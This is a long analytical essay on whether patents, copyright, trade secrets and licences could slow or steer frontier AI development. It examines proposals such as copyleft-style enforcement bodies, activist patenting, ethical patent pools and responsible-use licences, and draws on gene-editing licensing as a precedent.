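# Whether patents and other intellectual property rights can restrain frontier AI development

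## What intellectual property rights can forbid, and what frontier AI needs

Intellectual property law lets a person own an invention, a written or artistic work, or confidential business information, and sue others who use it without permission. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A developer is a company or state body that trains these models. Some writers have proposed using patents, copyright or licence terms to slow or steer frontier AI.

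*Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control over the pace of frontier AI, points out that each AI company can slow its own work but not its rivals'. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. Patents seem to offer a way around this problem because they already give one private party power over another, without any new statute or treaty.

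### The rights

A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention. A state grants it for a limited time in return for the inventor publishing how the invention works. The U.S. Code, the collection of US federal statutes, ends the term 20 years after the application (*Contents and term of patent; provisional rights*). The USPTO, the US patent office, stresses that the owner receives only a right to exclude others, not a right to use the invention, so the owner of a newer patent may still need permission from the owner of an older one.

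To be patented, an invention must be new, useful and not obvious. The USPTO does not grant patents on laws of nature or abstract ideas, which matters for AI because many advances are close to pure mathematics. Once issued, a patent binds everyone in the country, including people who independently come up with the same invention, though US law has a defence for some earlier commercial users. The USPTO cannot enforce the patents it grants. The owner has to find the infringer, sue in federal court and, often, defend the patent against a claim that it is invalid.

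Copyright protects original works, such as novels, photographs and computer programs, as soon as someone writes them down or records them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?*, only the owner may copy, adapt, distribute, perform or display the work, with exceptions such as fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without consent. Protection lasts for the author's life plus 70 years or, for works that employees make for an employer, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter. Owners enforce copyright by suing, and must apply to register a US work before they sue.

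Copyright does not cover the idea, procedure or method behind a work. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), or TRIPS, sets minimum rules for members' laws and also excludes mathematical concepts from copyright. So a developer that reads a rival's paper and writes its own code for the same technique does not infringe the copyright in the paper.

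A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects, for no fixed term, only while its owner keeps it confidential. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) section covers methods, designs, formulas and code, provided that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep them secret and that they have value because others do not know them. The owner can sue only over misappropriation, which roughly means getting the secret by theft, bribery, spying or breach of confidence, or knowingly using what someone else got that way. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil proceedings* section, the owner has three years to sue after discovering the misappropriation, or after reasonable diligence would have revealed it. The Attorney General may also ask a court for an order, and the U.S. Code makes it a crime to steal a trade secret for the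 benefit of a foreign government.

A private licence is permission from a rights holder, usually for money and sometimes with conditions on use. It depends on the underlying right, so it restrains only people who need the permission. Copyleft, which the programmer Richard Stallman devised in the 1980s, is a famous kind of licence with a purpose other than money. It uses the copyright in a program to guarantee that every later recipient also gets the source code. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that AI is now weakening copyleft, because a capable coding assistant can rewrite a copyleft program into equivalent code that its user may release on any terms. Copyleft always had this gap, because copyright never covered what a program does, but rewriting programs by hand cost too much.

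Patents are also territorial. A US patent has no effect abroad, and an inventor who wants protection elsewhere must apply country by country or through a regional office. Copyright law is territorial too, according to guidance from the University of California, although the WTO requires members to treat each other's nationals no worse than their own. The US trade secret statute, by contrast, applies to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act furthering the offence took place in the United States.

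Legislators created intellectual property rights to reward invention and authorship, not to control danger. The US Constitution lets Congress grant them "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". TRIPS calls them "private rights" and lists their objectives as innovation and the spread of technology. A patent holder may use a patent, sell it, mortgage it or leave it unused, without explaining the choice to the public. TRIPS does let states refuse a patent where they must prevent an invention's commercial use to protect life, health or public order, and US law restricts patents on inventions that relate exclusively to atomic weapons. But refusing a patent doesn't stop anyone from building the invention, so a ban requires some other law. Anyone who hopes to keep a dangerous training method out of use by patenting it must first publish instructions clear enough for a skilled person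 to follow.

### The inputs

Building a frontier model takes algorithms (the methods for designing and training it), data, chips and skilled people. The rights touch these very unevenly.

| Input | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Methods that pass the tests for a patent | The code, but not the method | Unpublished methods and code |
| Data | Nothing in the data itself | Texts, images and other works; the selection or arrangement of a collection | Private datasets |
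| Chips | Circuits and manufacturing processes | Software that runs on them | Manufacturing know-how |
| Skilled people | Nothing | Nothing | Secrets they carry, but not the people |

Algorithms are the natural target for a patent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that ideas about AI leak quickly and that researchers have replicated breakthroughs from very little information, but suggests that intellectual property law might matter more if new ideas become the source of progress. A leak ruins a trade secret but leaves a patent intact. Developers that value secrecy may still not want patents, because the duty to disclose can be onerous for them (Calvin and Leung, *Who owns artificial intelligence?*, 2020).

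The difficulty with data is the number of owners. Almost everyone who has written a blog post or taken a photograph owns a copyright, so a developer that trains on text from the web copies the work of a vast number of people. Any of them might have a claim, but very few own anything essential to training a model.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to advanced chips as necessary both for frontier training and for running models at scale. Besides patents, TRIPS requires a separate right in a chip's layout, lasting at least ten years in most cases. This right forbids importing, selling or otherwise distributing chips with a copied layout, so a developer that buys chips domestically and runs them is not the obvious defendant. Companies that own rights in chips mostly earn money by selling chips or licensing designs, so they have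 little reason to refuse a sale or license.

No intellectual property right gives a company ownership of a researcher. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, an instruction for juries in the western United States, confirms that information an employee has memorised at work may be a trade secret. But the federal trade secret statute bars courts from using an injunction to stop someone from taking a job. Any conditions a court places on the new job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows.

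### What it means to restrain a developer

In the strongest sense, restraining a developer means making it give up a model or a line of work. *The Closing Window* (2026) uses roughly this sense when it asks whether governments that came to see further frontier development as an unacceptable risk could still impose sufficient restrictions. The plan it considers would set thresholds on compute (the computing power used in training), gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. No patent works on that scale, because even an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, binds the parties to a lawsuit rather than a whole industry.

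A right might instead delay the work while the developer waits for a trial to end or spends months replacing a method. It might allow the work to continue under conditions, such as testing models before release or refusing to sell to weapons makers. Or it might only raise the cost, through royalties, damages and lawyers' fees, and leave the developer free to proceed as planned.

A higher cost changes a developer's plans only if it is large relative to the expected return. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in the eleven months to August 2026, Anthropic alone entered compute agreements that the news outlet The Information values at up to $517 billion, much of it in commitments that run for years. A $1 billion award against the company would be about 0.2% of that.

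### Six conditions and one patent

An intellectual property right can stop a developer only if six conditions all hold. An invented case illustrates them. A small research company with no products owns a US patent on a training method that cuts the compute needed for a frontier model by 30%. A large developer uses the method without permission. The company's founders think the developer's models are dangerous and want it to stop.

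1. The right covers something the developer cannot easily do without. Here the developer could go back to the older method. If compute is the whole cost, a training run that costs $1 billion with the patented method costs about $1.43 billion without it (1 ÷ 0.7). The patent is therefore worth up to $430 million a run to the developer, which would sooner do without the method than pay more.

2. The holder can detect the use and prove it. Training goes on inside the developer's data centres, and the finished model may carry no visible trace of the method. TRIPS offers some help with process patents: in certain cases a court must presume that an identical product came from the patented process unless the defendant proves otherwise. Whether two separately trained models are ever "identical" is doubtful.

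3. The holder wants to withhold the right, not sell it. The U.S. Code's *Infringement of patent* section permits this, since an owner who refuses to license a patent does not lose the power to enforce it. But the founders must turn down as much as $430 million for each run, and so must anyone who later acquires the patent. If they own it jointly with a university, either owner can license it without the other's consent, unless a contract forbids that. Large technology firms are seldom in the founders' position. They patent mainly for defence, Calvin and Leung argue, so that they can countersue anyone who sues them.

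4. A court orders a stop in time. Protection begins only when the patent issues, and US law extends the term if that takes more than three years, which gives an idea of the usual pace. For use between publication of the application, typically at about 18 months, and the grant, the owner can claim at most a reasonable royalty, meaning roughly what a willing user would have paid. Only then can the founders sue to stop the developer, which by that time may have moved on to another method. The court may also order payment and no stop.

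5. The government does not override the right. The US government may use any patented invention without the owner's permission, though it owes compensation. If the developer is training the model for the Defense Department, the founders may find that all they have is a claim for money.

6. The right reaches the place where the developer does the work. If the company applied only in the United States, the developer can train in a data centre abroad, and foreign competitors can use the method at home. Nor can the founders easily repair the omission, because in most countries publication before filing bars a patent.

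These six conditions are hard to meet together. If each held with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, all six would hold 53% of the time; at 0.7, the figure falls to 12%. Those probabilities are made up, and the conditions are not really independent. The first makes several of the others less likely, because the harder a method is to do without, the more a developer will offer for it and the more reason a government has to intervene.

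The thesis under test is that intellectual property cannot stop frontier AI development when a firm expects very large profits from it, or when a state sees it as a matter of national security. In those circumstances, rights holders would probably sell, courts would hesitate to order a shutdown, and governments would use their powers. The thesis could still be true if developers had to pay heavily, so it does not imply that they can ignore these rights. Evidence against it would be a case in which a holder refused a generous offer and a leading developer gave up a model or a capability as a result, without getting it by another route.

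The strongest objection to this argument is that a full stop is the wrong standard, even if most of the argument is right. A delay of some months could give safety researchers or legislators time they would otherwise lack. Licensing on restrictive terms also requires less sacrifice from the holder than refusing to license, because the holder still gets paid. Calvin and Leung imagine developers pooling their patents and licensing them only to firms that keep to shared ethical standards, while taking care to comply with antitrust law. By this standard, a right that met three or four of the six conditions might be well worth having.

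The strength of this reply depends on who bears the delay. If a patent holds up one developer for six months while its competitors carry on, the frontier may advance at much the same speed under a different leader. But if every leading developer needs the patented method, the terms of its licence could spread through the whole industry. Even then, a developer has little reason to accept terms it dislikes if it expects a court to let it keep using the method in return for payment.

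## Proposals to restrain or steer AI with patents and licences

Most of the proposals call for conditions on the use of AI, and only a few call for people to stop building it. One of the most detailed is "Leveraging IP for AI governance", which Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner published in *Science* in 2023. In an Undark opinion piece, *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, Schmit and Wagner argue that legislation goes out of date before it can catch up with AI, and that voluntary guidelines carry no penalty. They say the owner of a work, by contrast, can revise its licence terms whenever a new risk appears and can sue people who break them.

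### Copyleft with an enforcement body

The three researchers call their scheme Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. It works like this:

1. A developer releases a model or a training dataset free of charge, under a licence with ethical conditions. Users might have to disclose the risks of their application, label deepfakes or report any bias they discover.
2. The licence follows the material. Someone who adapts the model, or trains a new one on the dataset, must accept the same terms and pass them on, so the conditions spread with each generation of derived work.
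3. Each owner hands its power to enforce the licence to a single quasi-governmental body, accountable to the community of AI developers.
4. That body pursues violators. It could also publish guidance, issue warnings or recalls for harmful models and data, and encourage whistleblowing and self-reporting.

The third step borrows from patent trolls, companies that buy patents and make money by suing over them. A lone researcher can seldom afford to sue a large company, but a body that holds the claims of many researchers might. Schmit and Wagner call such a body a "troll for good" and want it to have the power to fine offenders. A private owner can claim damages, or perhaps a sum that the licence fixed in advance, but the power to fine needs a statute. They leave open who would run the body, where it would sit and who would set the ethical standards.

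On this account, developers would join because they would otherwise lose access to a growing stock of shared models and data. That is a good reason for a start-up. To use invented figures, if building its own model would cost a start-up $50 million and complying with the conditions would cost $2 million, it would join. A frontier developer already has a better model than any in the pool, so membership might save it only $20 million of work on data, while the conditions might rule out products worth $1 billion. It would therefore stay out. More start-ups joining would not change that decision unless the pool came to hold something that the frontier developer needs and cannot make itself.

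Every proposal in this area faces the same difficulty, which is that a licence restrains only people who need permission. A developer does not need permission if it uses its own material, copies something the law leaves unprotected, or copies under an exception such as fair use. A contract can cover more than a copyright licence, because people can promise not to do things the law allows, but it binds only those who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley (2025) point out in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that if a user posts a model's outputs online and a competitor trains on them, the competitor has not agreed to the contract.

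Schmit and Wagner present CAITE as one approach among several, and suggest that regulators could consider compliance with it in their decisions. CAITE might well improve the behaviour of the many companies that build products on other people's models, but it gives no one power over a company that trains its own.

### Patents bought in order to refuse

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong by a writer who disclaims any knowledge of patent law, proposes refusing to license dangerous techniques at all. An inventor would develop a profitable but dangerous technique before anyone else, patent it and sue anyone who used it. Alternatively, a non-profit could buy such patents. Inventors would apply with evidence that their invention was both lucrative and harmful, and the more altruistic might accept less than industry would pay.

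The post's example is FlashAttention, a faster way of running transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. According to the post, if an activist had owned a patent on it, transformers would have been slower and AI less profitable, and fewer researchers would have worked on dangerous capabilities. The post concedes that FlashAttention might be an unpatentable abstract idea. The plan is attractive because the patent's owner would already want to slow AI. One commenter compares it to buying coal mines to leave the coal in the ground. Use-it-or-lose-it rules have hindered such purchases, but a patent owner in the United States may leave a patent unused.

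An obvious worry is that the activist brings the dangerous technique into the world. Another commenter likens this to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. The author replies that somebody will invent a profitable technology anyway. Whether that reply is good enough depends on when they would have invented it. If a competitor would have found the method three years later, a patent with a 20-year term could in principle block it for the remaining 17. If nobody would have found it for 25 years, the patent expires first and everyone can use the method five years earlier than they otherwise would have.

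A third commenter suggests skipping the research, patenting plausible ideas in bulk, and suing anyone who makes one of them work. The US system doesn't require a working prototype, but an application must still teach a skilled person how to carry out the invention. A patent on a guess is therefore vulnerable to invalidation, and a developer with billions at stake will pay lawyers to challenge it.

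One commenter estimates that the plan would also need a fund of hundreds of millions of dollars, and adds that the technology industry has faced patent trolls since about 1980 without becoming demoralised.

An argument about secrecy changed the author's mind. Large technology companies protect themselves from patent suits by acquiring their own patents and trading licences. If activists began suing AI companies, those companies might do the same, and each new patent would publish a method they now keep to themselves. The author replied that this was enough reason to give up activist patenting as a strategy against extinction risk from AI, but remained curious about its use in animal welfare and public health.

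The argument is good but not conclusive. A company's patents deter competitors from suing because the company could countersue over their products, and a non-profit with no products has little to fear from that. But in Calvin and Leung's scenario of widespread patent litigation, companies hide patentable work from rivals and hesitate to release models that could serve as evidence of infringement. A campaign of lawsuits could therefore increase or reduce disclosure, and the activists would have to spend the money without knowing which to expect.

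The post's author feared that a research exemption would leave academics free to use the patented method. Calvin and Leung report that the European Union has such an exemption but the United States does not, so a US patent could apply to university laboratories too, which strengthens the post's case.

A broader version of the idea, which has circulated online since 2012, is to patent every conceivable route to human-level AI in every country that grants patents, and to refuse licences until someone has shown how to build it safely. This would make the problem of publication much worse. Developers that respect patents would hold back, leaving the work to those that ignore them, including governments with military aims, which could use the published designs.

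### Pools with ethical conditions

Calvin and Leung themselves suggest an option that is less demanding for patent owners, a patent pool, in which several owners license their patents together. Eight companies, including Samsung and Toshiba, did this for DVD technology, so that manufacturers could get their licences in one place instead of approaching each company. A pool of AI patents could work the same way but refuse to license makers of autonomous weapons, for example, and expel members that broke its standards.

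Companies already have a selfish reason to join a patent pool, because members don't sue each other. Google and several other technology companies belong to the Open Invention Network, which protects developers of the Linux operating system from patent suits. Ethical conditions could be added to this kind of arrangement.

Competition law is the main obstacle. A single company that refuses to license its patents is usually within its rights. When competitors refuse together, they may be using ethics as a pretext to shut out a rival, and Calvin and Leung advise caution over such joint refusals. The legal risk rises with the pool's usefulness. Developers can ignore a pool that holds only a few minor patents. If it holds every essential patent, it can impose its standards on the whole industry, but it can also keep newcomers out, which is what competition authorities look for. Calvin and Leung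 note that a concentrated industry would make coordination easier. Concentration would presumably also make the authorities more suspicious.

Leading AI developers would own many of the patents, and they are unlikely to agree on a standard that stops their own work. Users can also resist licence terms. Facebook tried to add a term to the licence for React, its open-source software, under which anyone who brought a patent suit against Facebook would lose the right to use React. Software developers objected, and Facebook dropped the plan.

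### Licences on models

Developers have adopted one such proposal, Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) present these licences as a middle course between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it, as OpenAI at first did with its language model GPT-2. The owner publishes the model with a list of forbidden uses. For instance, the licence for an image-recognition model that performs badly in poor light could prohibit its use in surveillance.

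An owner who discovers a violation could sue for breach of contract and for infringement, or cut off access if the model runs on the owner's servers. Contractor and colleagues expect much of the effect to come before any enforcement, because large organisations have lawyers who check the licence of every tool and will often obey a restriction just to avoid the risk of a suit. The wording has to be precise, though. The licence of JSON, a common data format, requires users to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and most people can convince themselves that they meet that standard.

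Contractor and colleagues regard adoption as perhaps the biggest problem. They cite studies of open-source software in which permissive licences drew more contributors, sometimes leading people to abandon a competing project with a stricter licence. An owner who adds conditions may therefore lose users to one who adds none.

Henderson and Lemley also think that these licences have a weak legal basis. A developer mainly releases the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Copyright probably does not cover the weights, because they are purely functional, and mostly does not cover the model's outputs. If so, the developer has no copyright in them to license. The developer could rely on contract law instead, but some US courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying material that copyright does not protect.

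When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, although good test cases existed. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion prohibited harassment, but people used it to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, sued the owners of websites that adapted open models for this purpose. One expert interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) doubted that copyright law or European database rights fit model weights, and the study warns that developers may wrongly assume that users are obeying the ethical terms. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists the enforceability of these licences as an unsolved problem.

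Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them. California combines legislation with licensing. Its AI Transparency Act requires developers to include a licence term that keeps AI-generated content traceable, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled the traceability feature. A developer that ignores these requirements breaks the statute, so the licence does not depend on copyright for its force.

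Even an enforceable responsible-use licence would do little to restrain frontier AI development. The developer writes the licence for its customers to follow, and nothing in it prevents the developer from training a larger model.

### Licences on training data

Owners of training data can also use licences to impose conditions on AI developers. *The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a licence for open-source code whose obligations would carry over to any generative model trained on it. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, the model would count as a derivative work of the code, and its developer would have to make key information about its architecture and training data freely available. That would be a severe condition for a company whose business depends on keeping such information secret.

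Such a licence works only if training on the code requires the programmer's permission. If training is fair use, the developer can ignore the licence. Developers have so far shown little concern for copyleft authors' wishes. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) found that the vast majority of the popular code models it examined had been trained on open-source code, several of them on datasets that included copyleft code. Only InCoder's developers had tried to leave such code out. And if AI can rewrite a copyleft program cheaply, as *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues, a developer might not need to train on the original.

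The licence also promotes openness, which is different from restraint. In the 2026 journal version, Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that open-source AI carries a higher risk of misuse and that the licence would need regulation alongside it. Someone who fears frontier models may not want the leading developers to publish how they make them. The licence would slow a developer only if the developer chose to give up the code rather than disclose its methods, and if its model were noticeably worse without the code.

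A simpler option is a licence that forbids AI training. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025), on academic publishing, suggests adding a "no train" label to the standard licences of Creative Commons, a non-profit whose terms authors use to share their work, but notes that enforcement is uncertain because outsiders cannot see what is in the training datasets. However, Hollich (2026), presenting Creative Commons' own guidance in *Keeping the Internet Human*, advises authors to choose the most permissive licence that meets their goals, because stricter ones hinder human readers and do little to keep AI companies out.

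### The gene-editing precedent

Ethical conditions on a patent licence have worked at least once, in gene editing. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre in Massachusetts, holds important US patents on CRISPR, a technique for changing DNA at a chosen point. The institute offers licences to plant and animal breeders, but its *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture* bans two uses. The first is making sterile seeds, which farmers cannot save and replant. The second is making a gene drive, a genetic change that nearly all offspring inherit, so it can spread through a whole population within a few generations.

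Scientific American reported that the agricultural company Monsanto took a licence on these terms. The seed company Pioneer later combined its CRISPR patents with the Broad Institute's in a joint licence, which according to Seed World excludes gene drives and tobacco products for human use. This resembles the conditional patent pool that Calvin and Leung have in mind. The Broad's *Licensing gene editing systems* reports more than 200 non-exclusive licences across all fields since 2014. The institute grants none for human germline editing, which makes changes that a person's descendants would inherit.

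Companies accepted the terms mainly because they needed the patents. *In vivo Genome Editing Therapeutic Approaches for Neurological Disorders* explains that a company cannot sell a CRISPR therapy without a licence to the key patents, and that inventing a different editing tool would take years of basic research. A few institutions own most of the foundational patents, and *Beyond the Edit*, a review of cereal breeding, describes checking for the necessary permissions as a routine step before commercial use. It also helps that companies have to sell seeds and medicines openly, whereas they can keep a training method inside a data centre.

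The bans were also easy for Monsanto to obey, because it gave up gene drives and sterile seeds but kept nearly everything else it might want to do with CRISPR. A frontier developer could probably accept similar terms, such as a ban on one kind of weapon. But a ban on training its next model would take away the business that made the licence worth having, so the developer would have strong reasons to fight the ban or look for a substitute for the patented technology.

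Even the Broad's control has large gaps. Academic and non-profit researchers need no written licence. *Can gene editing reduce postharvest waste and loss* reports that the University of California, which disputes the Broad's US rights, holds the CRISPR rights in most of Europe and in China, Australia and Singapore. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues note in *The rise of the ethical license* that Chinese scientists went ahead with experiments on human embryos despite calls to hold off on clinical uses of germline editing. The 200 licences show that companies will sign such terms, but not that a court would enforce them against a company that changed its mind.

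According to MIT Technology Review's *Stop gene spills before they happen*, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt planned a stricter approach for gene drives, using a patent to make laboratories either publish their gene-drive work openly and follow agreed safety procedures or work on something else. Patent owners traditionally leave basic researchers alone, but the law does not require them to. The law professor Jacob Sherkow thought Esvelt's plan could work, "although he might have to sue people".

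By 2020 Esvelt had told the European Parliament, in *Briefing on Gene Drive Technology*, that intellectual property prevented any for-profit use of gene drives. His is the closest example of an inventor who holds a foundational patent and wants to limit its use. But it is a weak test of whether patents can restrain a technology that promises large profits, because the main promise of gene drives is in public health and conservation, and no company had hundreds of billions of dollars at stake.

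### What rights holders want

Few owners of rights relevant to AI resemble Esvelt. Large technology companies hold patents mostly to deter lawsuits, and patent trolls want settlements. A troll may threaten to shut down a product, but it gains more from the threat than from a shutdown, because a discontinued product generates no royalties.

Researchers who work for an AI developer normally assign their inventions to it, so the people best placed to invent an essential training method seldom own the patent and can seldom refuse to license it on principle. A university or non-profit laboratory more plausibly could, as the Broad Institute could with CRISPR. But the Broad also made commercial deals, giving one company, Editas Medicine, an exclusive licence for human therapies.

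Copyright owners are fighting AI companies, mostly over payment. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) counts more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies. It was written for the Copyright Alliance, a trade group for rights holders that promotes AI licensing. Mondaq's *Copyright Owners v AI Developers* (2026) describes claims by almost 40 independent British publishers in February 2026, and a coalition of the BBC, the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian* and others that wants common standards for licensing their work to developers.

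The same article describes a deal that Disney and OpenAI announced in December 2025. It would let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, use more than 200 Disney characters for three years, and it came with a $1 billion equity investment in OpenAI. A rights owner with a stake that large in a developer has a strong interest in the developer's success. OpenAI shut Sora down in March 2026, which effectively ended the arrangement, but Mondaq does not indicate that Disney had withdrawn its permission.

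Even proposals for stronger rights tend to aim at securing payment. Tech Policy Press' *Copyright Law Wasn't Built for the AI Era. We Need Learnright* proposes adding a new exclusive right to US copyright law that would require AI companies to license works before training on them and pay market-based fees. Creators could use such a right to refuse licences, and some surely would, since some authors object to AI at any price.

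A developer can leave those authors' books out. If it trains on a million books and a thousand writers with one book each refuse, it loses 0.1% of the collection. The model probably loses a smaller share of its ability, because other books cover much of the same ground. Refusals would hurt the developer only if they came from a large share of all owners at once, or from the sole owner of something with no substitute. Authors have never coordinated on that scale, and each could still accept a fee to break ranks. A patent is more likely than a book to have no substitute, provided that a single patent can cover a method that frontier developers are unable to work around.

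## Patents on AI methods: coverage, detection and delay

A patent's claims, the numbered sentences at the end of the document, define what its owner can forbid. Someone infringes a claim only by doing everything it lists. A developer who uses four steps of a claimed five-step training method normally does not infringe, although courts sometimes treat a close substitute for the missing step as the step itself.

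A short patent claim covers what more people do, but it is also more likely to describe something already done, which makes it invalid. Each added detail makes the claim less likely to be invalid but easier to avoid.

The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, a non-profit that licenses the university's inventions, sued Anthropic over two patents in July 2026, and one of them shows how narrow a claim can be. *Method and apparatus for constructing, using and reusing components and structures* (Birdwell, Dean and Schuman, 2018) claims a way of building a network of circuits modelled on nerve cells. The first claim requires a two-dimensional array of circuit elements that act as neurons and synapses, with a programmable delay or distance in the synapses. The structure must be determined by an evolutionary process, which varies designs and keeps the better ones. The network must also control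 an outside machine or process when a signal processor predicts that a component will fail. The claim has other requirements too, and an infringer would have to meet all of them.

### The bar on abstract ideas

A patent claim can be new and precise and still be invalid because of its subject matter. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court applied the rule against patenting abstract ideas to software. The patents covered using a computer as an intermediary to reduce the risk that one party to a deal would fail to pay. Under the Court's test, a judge asks whether a claim is directed to an abstract idea and, if so, whether it adds anything inventive beyond an instruction to carry out the idea on a computer. The Court found no such addition and held the patents invalid.

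The Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals, applied the test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive owned patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes to show in which cities. The court held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough to qualify for a patent. Retraining the model as new data arrives did not help either, because machine learning normally works that way. Recentive would have had to disclose an improvement in the machine learning itself.

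The US patent office has become friendlier to AI inventions. In *Ex parte Desjardins* (September 2025), an appeals panel including the office's director overturned a finding that a DeepMind application was too abstract to patent. The application described a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability at earlier ones, which the panel regarded as an improvement in how the model works. The panel also warned that excluding AI from the patent system would endanger American leadership in the field. The office made the decision a precedent in November 2025 and in December told its examiners to follow it.

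The two decisions are compatible because both favour better ways of training over new uses for ordinary training. This helps the small company in the invented example, whose patented method cuts the compute for a frontier model by 30%. But the office's policy does not bind judges, so a patent granted under that policy may still fail when its owner tries to enforce it.

A patent owner can have a good invention, describe it well and still lose because of a few words in the claims. TQ Delta, which holds patents on data transmission, sued the satellite broadcaster DISH over two patents that share a single description of the invention, a way of scrambling signals to avoid peaks in power. In October 2026 a Delaware judge found the disputed claims of one patent eligible and those of the other ineligible. Legal 500's *Same Specification, But Different Results* (2026) attributes the difference to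 the wording of the claims.

### Challenging a patent or working around it

A developer can also challenge a patent by showing that an earlier publication described the method, that the method was obvious, or that the patent does not explain the method well enough for a skilled reader to carry it out. AI researchers publish so much that a search for earlier work has a fair chance of success. In court, the challenger needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the one used in most civil cases.

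Since 2012 challengers have had an alternative called inter partes review, in which the patent office reconsiders a patent in light of earlier patents and publications, using the ordinary civil standard of proof. Calvin and Leung identify the America Invents Act of 2011, which created this review, and *Alice* as the two changes that made broad software patents harder to claim and enforce. In 2025 the office began rejecting many more petitions for review, which has somewhat strengthened patent owners' position.

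It is often cheaper to change the method so that the patent no longer covers it. In the invented example, the patent is worth up to $430 million a run to the developer. Suppose the developer finds a variant that falls outside the claims and saves 25% of the compute instead of 30%. A run using the variant costs $1.07 billion, against $1 billion with the patented method, so the patent is now worth only about $70 million a run. The owner has lost more than four-fifths of its bargaining power. AI models that can rewrite a copyleft program can presumably help to look for such variants too.

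A developer cannot avoid liability for patent infringement by calling its training runs research. Calvin and Leung state that the United States has no research exemption, which is nearly right. Courts recognise one for experiments done out of idle curiosity or for amusement, but in *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) the Federal Circuit held that it does not protect research that furthers an institution's business. A university's business includes teaching students and winning grants, so the exemption seldom helps even universities. A patent on a training method can therefore be enforced against a developer that does not yet have a product to sell, or against an academic who uses the method to study whether models are safe.

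### Seeing inside a closed laboratory

Patents on training methods, which have the best chance of surviving *Alice*, are the hardest to enforce. Customers see only a model's answers and cannot tell from them whether it was trained with 30% less compute.

The owner's difficulty comes at the start of a lawsuit. A complaint has to include facts that make infringement plausible, and a judge can dismiss one based on guesswork. If the complaint survives, the case reaches discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The small company's lawyers could then demand training code, records of past runs and internal reports, and question the developer's engineers under oath. Discovery can expose almost everything about a training run, but an owner gets it only after finding enough evidence elsewhere. Courts also protect the developer's secrets, typically by letting only outside lawyers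 and hired experts inspect the source code, often on a computer with no internet connection. The small company's founders might never see it.

Developers still publish some papers, which patent owners can check for signs of infringement. Downloadable weights reveal a model's structure, but much less about its training. A former employee may know exactly which methods a developer used but will usually have signed a confidentiality agreement, and a patent owner who persuades them to break it could face a trade secret suit.

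What a product does is much easier to check, and plaintiffs choose their targets accordingly. The legal technology company AI.Law sued a competitor over software that turns raw material into formatted legal documents, according to ABA Journal's *AI.Law sues competitor Eve Legal for alleged patent infringement*. *5 AI Cos. Sued Over Neural Network Patent In Delaware* (Weld, 2026) reports that the owner of a single neural-network patent sued five companies with products for transcription, speech-to-text and customer service in May 2026. These companies are much smaller than the frontier developers, but anyone can try their products.

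OpenAI has also faced such a suit. In November 2025 MITII, a Californian company, alleged that OpenAI's video app, Sora, infringed four patents on turning written messages into animated speech. Ex Parte's *Mitii Inc v. Openai Global LLC* points out that the asserted claims of all four patents require a "well-known animation character", which might not cover a realistic video of an unknown person. But the patents' description gives a selfie as an example of a character. If the court adopted the narrower meaning, OpenAI could have avoided the patents by refusing to animate famous characters, without changing how it trains its models.

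### From filing to verdict

The Tennessee patent shows how long the process can realistically take. The inventors filed a provisional application, which reserves a date, in October 2013 and a full application a year later. The patent office published the application in April 2015 and granted the patent in July 2018, three years and nine months after the full application. The foundation sued eight years after the grant. The patent's 20-year term should end in about October 2034, not counting any extension for slow examination.

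An owner with an older application still pending can get patents much faster by filing new applications that keep the original date. The claims may be new as long as the old description supports them, so the owner can watch what the industry does and write claims to match. *Iterative attention-based neural network training and processing* (2025), a patent by Steven Flinn and Naomi Moneypenny, belongs to a chain of applications that goes back to January 2016. They filed this one in December 2024 and received the patent in August 2025, just over eight months later. Its immediate predecessor, issued in May 2025 according to the patent database TREA, also took about eight months. However, the term still runs from the earliest full application in the chain, so about half of it had passed by the time this patent was issued.

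The table adds a lawsuit to each of these routes. It assumes, as rough guesses, that the owner sues on the day of the grant, a verdict takes two and a half years and an appeal takes one more. It also assumes one new frontier model every three months, which is slow for 2026, when leading developers sometimes released new models within weeks of each other.

| Stage | New invention | New claims on an old application |
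|---|---|---|
| Application to grant | 3 years 9 months | 8 months |
| Complaint to verdict (assumed) | 2 years 6 months | 2 years 6 months |
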